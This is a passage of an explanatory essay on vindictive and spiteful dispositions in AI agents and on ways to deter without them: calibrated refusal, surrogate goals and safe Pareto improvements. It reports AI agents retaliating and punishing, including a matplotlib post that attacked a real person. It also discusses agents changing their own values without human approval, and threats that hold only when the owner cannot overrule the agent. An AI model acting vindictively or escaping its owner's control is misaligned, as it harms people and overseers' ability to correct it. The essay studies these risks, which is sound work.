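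So these models could write programs that punish without being instructed to be vengeful. But they did not rely on the kind of conditional program that would protect A in a one-off raid. Tit for tat responds to earlier moves, and there are none before A's only encounter with B. The agents could also replace their programs after every match, so each program bound its author only briefly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that published writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma may have influenced the models' strategies. A model trained on many descriptions of tit for tat may write it without working out why it is useful.

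### How training could produce spite

None of these experiments shows where a disposition to retaliate comes from. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an AI spiteful.

One is the economists' mechanism, in which spite pays because others give in to it. None of the experiments above tests this.

Another is selection by rank, which rewards an agent for harming its rivals even if nobody reacts. An agent that learned to compete this way might keep doing so when rank doesn't matter. Some models make this kind of choice in the *neuralFOMO* contest, but the contest doesn't show that they learned it through selection by rank.

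A third possibility is imitation. If people in the training examples retaliate when it brings them no benefit, a model that is disposed to retaliate will predict their behaviour well. Of the four explanations, this one best fits the indignant tone of the matplotlib post and the language of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment mentioned emotion more often than people's explanations did.

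A vindictive disposition that worked well in training may become excessive in other situations. Macé and colleagues suggest this happened to people. Vengefulness probably arose because it deterred attacks, yet various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, which is far more than deterrence requires.

Such excess can survive training just as the harshness of grim trigger can. Suppose two versions of A are trained in a world where nobody raids an agent that retaliates. One version would lose 3 by retaliating and the other would lose 300. Both keep 10 in every encounter, so training does not favor the milder one. If raids then occur by mistake in 1% of encounters after release, the milder version averages 9.93 and the harsher one averages 6.96. Testers who watched only training encounters would have seen no difference.

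Macé and colleagues add that training may favour simple motives. "Hurt whoever wrongs you" may be easier for a network to learn than calculating when punishment is worthwhile. An agent could then start out punishing because it works and end up wanting to punish for its own sake.

### How much comes from the instructions

In most of this research, part of the motive to punish came from the instructions. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents received strategies in words, some of which told them to punish defectors or those who failed to punish, and they did so very reliably. When the model had to set the severity of the punishments itself, it chose ones too weak to stop defectors from taking over by the second iteration. The models in *Outraged AI* were too harsh, punishing people for keeping a single extra point. A model may therefore punish too harshly in one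 set-up and too leniently in another.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often reversed their behaviour when the prompts changed from English to Vietnamese. This would be unexpected if the models had a stable disposition to take revenge.

Retaliation can do harm even when the agent is playing a role. The matplotlib post attacked a real person, whether its author was angry or only playing an angry programmer. Developers also give agents roles in ordinary use, so behaviour that depends on a prompt can still be typical of the agents people meet.

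The dependence on prompts matters more for deterrence. A's owner can tell A to be vengeful by adding a sentence to its instructions, and B can read that sentence far more easily than it can interpret A's weights. But the owner can also delete the sentence after a raid, and B can't be sure that A will obey it when retaliating would also hurt A. A vengeful motive trained into the weights would be harder to remove, but also harder for B to detect.

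To test whether an agent has a lasting desire for revenge, researchers would have to wrong the agent itself, tell it who was responsible, and let it retaliate at a real loss to itself when it expects no further dealings and nobody is watching. They would also have to avoid mentioning punishment, feelings or rivalry, and repeat the test with different wordings and sizes of loss. None of these experiments met all of those conditions, so they show that language models can act vengefully but not that any of them has such a desire.

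## Ways to deter without vindictiveness

To deter a raid, A only has to make B expect to do worse by raiding than by staying at home. If A is vindictive, it may do far more harm than deterrence requires, and may do it by mistake or after the threat has already failed. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the benefit of a believable threat while doing less harm.

### Refusing just often enough

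Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer offers 3. If responders always accept such offers, proposers have no reason to offer more. Always refusing them means proposers gain nothing from greed, but the two agents also lose all 10 whenever they honestly disagree about what is fair.

Calibrated refusal, the rule that removed the advantage of locking in a demand for 60%, lies between the two. The responder accepts the 3 with a probability just under 5/7, or about 71%, so the proposer expects slightly less than the 5 it could have had. The same reasoning sets a limit for every unfair offer:

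| Offer to the responder | Proposer would keep | Acceptance stays below | Proposer's average stays below | Responder's average stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

A proposer who sincerely believes it deserves 6 still gets a deal about five times in six. The program that retaliated against 70% of raids used the same idea.

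The idea goes back to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. His version doesn't use chance, but a commenter, Shlomi, later described one that does. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents that know each other's source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. If one agent insists on defecting once while the other always cooperates, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. Yudkowsky would refuse this deal, even though 9 is more than 8, because accepting it would invite everyone to propose it. But if the other agent thinks a fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for him, he would accept 11 for it and 10 for himself. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would get if both always cooperated, so it gains nothing by adopting a self-serving idea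 of fairness.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a more lenient rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If two agents each claim 6 of the 10, they get 4 each. However, an agent loses nothing by understating what the other deserves. Another commenter pointed out that "petty sadists", who slightly enjoy another's loss, would therefore understate it, and that even a small penalty would stop them.

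But the penalty must grow with the proposer's spite. Suppose the proposer is mildly spiteful, as in the externality game, and subtracts a third of the responder's payoff from its own. It values an even split at 3.33 and a 7–3 split at 6, so the responder must accept the 7–3 offer less than 56% of the time to deter it, compared with 71% for a proposer without spite. A proposer that cares only about the gap between their payoffs values an even split at 0 and prefers any chance of a larger share, so the responder can remove the incentive only by always refusing.

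Whether refusals deter greedy offers also depends on how other agents behave. If one responder in ten accepts anything, the rest must accept an offer of 3 less than 68% of the time to keep such offers unprofitable. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't deter anyone who can get the same offer again elsewhere. Likewise, a proposer that could repeat its offer once after a refusal would average about 6.4.

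Calibrated refusal requires agents to have some definition of fairness, and Yudkowsky assumes they do. It also requires a commitment device, because a responder that has already received an offer of 3 does better by accepting it than by refusing it. But the device can be a line of code, so the responder doesn't need to want to hurt the proposer.

### Threats against something harmless

Each refusal still destroys the whole 10. Safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were, can reduce the losses from a failed negotiation.

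Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both commissions demand it, the countries' armies fight. The countries could instead agree to send only their leaders, but reward the commissions as if a clash still meant war:

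| Commissions' decisions | Commissions' rewards | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs with leaders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should bargain in the same way. The countries don't have to predict how often the commissions will clash, because the change helps whenever they clash and otherwise makes no difference. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

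Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests that an agent adopt an otherwise meaningless goal as a "honeypot", in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent values. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's AI agent cares as much about stopping her from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

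In the extortion case, A demands 4 of B's goods and threatens an attack that would reduce A's payoff by 3 and B's by 6. Suppose B's agent responds to a threat by A to burn 2.9 of A's own wealth exactly as it would to a threat of attack. A then does slightly better by threatening to burn its wealth, and if B refuses and A carries out the threat, B keeps 10 instead of 4.

But B has to know how much A would lose by attacking, and Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this kind of private information as a key obstacle. If A would really lose only 1 by attacking, A would still rather threaten to attack. If B guesses 1 and A would really lose 3, B has given A a threat that A would lose much less by carrying out, and A may use it more often.

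Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. They wanted models to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as to the ordinary one, without giving in more often to pointless threats.

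Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, closely followed by a procedure with three separate prompts. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. Because that context leaves out the original threat, its harmlessness can't make the model's response bolder. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

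These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The experiment supports the claim that a model can treat the two threats alike, but it doesn't test whether a threatener would believe this and threaten the money instead, because it had no threatener who could choose what to threaten.

### Honouring a war that nobody fights

Agents can simulate a conflict instead of fighting. They make the same demands as before, but if these clash, they honour the result of a simulated war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a simple version, a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Suppose the territory is worth 10, A would win 60% of the time, and each side would lose 3 by fighting. On average, a war would leave A with 3 and B with 1,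 while the lottery would leave them with 6 and 4.

The agents must still bargain as if failing to agree would lead to a real war. To avoid a real war, A would have accepted any offer above 3, so B could have given A 4 and kept 6. If A now holds out for 6 because failure is less harmful, B can keep only 4 and would then have reason to reject the lottery.

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would individually choose such an arrangement. In their model, each agent submits a program with a default plan and a fallback outcome that is better for both sides than a clash. If the default plans would clash and both programs propose the same fallback, the agents take it. Otherwise, each follows its default plan. Adding a fallback therefore can't hurt an agent, as long as others don't bargain harder against agents that offer one.

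This belief about others is the main condition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, add that agents must commit independently of each other and that everyone must know that every commitment is credible. Some improvements may require less transparency. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise to disarm.

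### Rival improvements, bigger demands and closed doors

Two agents may prefer different fallbacks and so repeat their original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One time slot gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, a third gives them 1 each, and no meeting gives them nothing. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, each might also insist on that slot as the fallback.

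Their solution is for each program to list several acceptable fallbacks, including one that gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. The other side can't profit by holding out for that fallback, so an agent can offer it at little risk. Under their assumptions, every agent then gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The assistants would get at least 1 each. In the raid, the efficient outcomes range from peace to an unresisted raid, so a clash would leave A with at least 6 and B with at least 0, instead of 3 and −2.

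This limits the damage from a clash but doesn't guarantee either side more than it would get by giving in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also reports that, because the method offers the fallback unconditionally, the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center has yet to confirm that the proof still holds.

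An agent may also demand more from the start if it expects failure to be harmless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose B's agent has a surrogate goal and treats A's burning 3 as a loss of 6. A can then deter the agent by threatening to burn 3, and a false alarm no longer hurts B. But B's owner would lose nothing real after a raid, and so has an incentive to order one. The threat deters raids only if the agent decides whether to raid and the owner can't overrule it.

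One possible safeguard is to require that an agent make the same demand whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. The Center describes an agent that meets this requirement but may still cause trouble. The agent demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side would not take part. When it meets an agent outside the arrangement, it risks a real fight over the extra 10%.

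Early commitments could also rule out these options. The Center suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, because whoever sets the demands then has something to lose. Developers might also block surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal when it can't reach a human. The Center proposes an exception for this case and considers the added risk minimal, but the exception relies on the AI to judge correctly whether a change of values is really a surrogate goal.

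### Whether an agent that wants to do harm could agree

A vindictive A gives up revenge it values if a simulated fight replaces a real one. After a raid, an A that values revenge at 5 would therefore agree to the simulation only for a payment of more than 2, the same as when B pays it to delete its taste for revenge. Both can gain from such a deal as long as A values revenge at less than 9, the total that retaliation would destroy. But B still profits from raiding unless it has to return at least the 4 it took.

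Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that payments between the parties make safe improvements possible in many more randomly generated games. If the parties can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the outcome, safe improvements exist in essentially every game except constant-sum games, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

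Extreme spite makes a game constant-sum. If A and B each care only about the gap between their payoffs, anything that pleases one displeases the other equally, so no deal can please both. Milder spite still leaves room for agreement. If a fight would lower each side's payoff by 3 and each counts a third of the other's loss as a gain, each is 2 worse off by fighting.

A symbolic defeat might satisfy a vengeful agent that wants to see the offender beaten, but a simulated defeat gives nothing to one that wants the offender to suffer. The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent for safe improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer see a use for improvements that only one side has to adopt when the other side consists of people. People can't make finely tuned commitments, but their ideas of fairness and taste for retribution may commit them to resist tricks that leave them worse off.

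If A hasn't yet become vindictive, it should prefer a safe improvement that deters B equally well, because A then loses less when the threat fails. However, A can make itself vindictive without B's help, whereas a surrogate goal in B's agent or a simulated war needs B's cooperation. If B expects A to yield, B has no reason to cooperate.

### Training models to want less harm

Developers could also try to prevent the wish to harm from forming by selecting agents by absolute score rather than rank. Suppose an agent in training can either raise its own score by 2 points or give up 1 point to lower its rival's score by 5. If the developer selects by rank, the attack is better because it improves the agent's score relative to its rival's by 4 points, compared with 2. The agent does better to raise its own score when only absolute scores count.

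Macé and colleagues suggest selecting on absolute scores, removing some zero-sum games, filtering out spiteful examples, and telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in conflicts. Developers could also reward a model for benefiting others, or look for situations that provoke the model and penalise its spiteful responses. Zero-sum games are harder to remove when a safety method relies on them, as in debate, where models argue against each other.

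A model should still be able to punish. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers need tests that separate useful punishment from spite. One test, which Macé and colleagues propose, is to examine the reasoning behind a punishment. Developers could also offer the model a choice of penalties. With the alarm that was right about 95% of the time, taking 4.4 from B deterred it as well as taking 6 did. A model that understands this and still takes 6 is probably not punishing only to deter.

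Such training may not have a lasting effect. If a model's final goals develop from motives it acquires early, developers would have to predict which motives the training produces and how these later combine. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that this is possible, but think some changes may be easy enough to be worth making anyway.

A milder agent might also get worse deals. Macé and colleagues accept this risk but expect it to be small, since they doubt other agents will react much to the change. They add that changes to training matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. In that case, an AI that bargains badly is not losing anything on its developers' behalf.

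In the raid example, A gains from dropping its vindictive disposition only if few enough raiders notice the change. Suppose one raider in ten attacks regardless, and the rest would stay away from a vindictive A. Without the disposition, A saves 3 against each determined raider but loses 4 to every other raider that notices. It comes out ahead only if fewer than one in twelve of those others notice. If three raiders in ten attack regardless, the limit rises to about a third.

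Transparency weakens the reply, because if B can inspect A, it would usually notice. So a transparent A would need another deterrent, such as a program that retaliates just often enough to deter raids and that its owner can't switch off after one.
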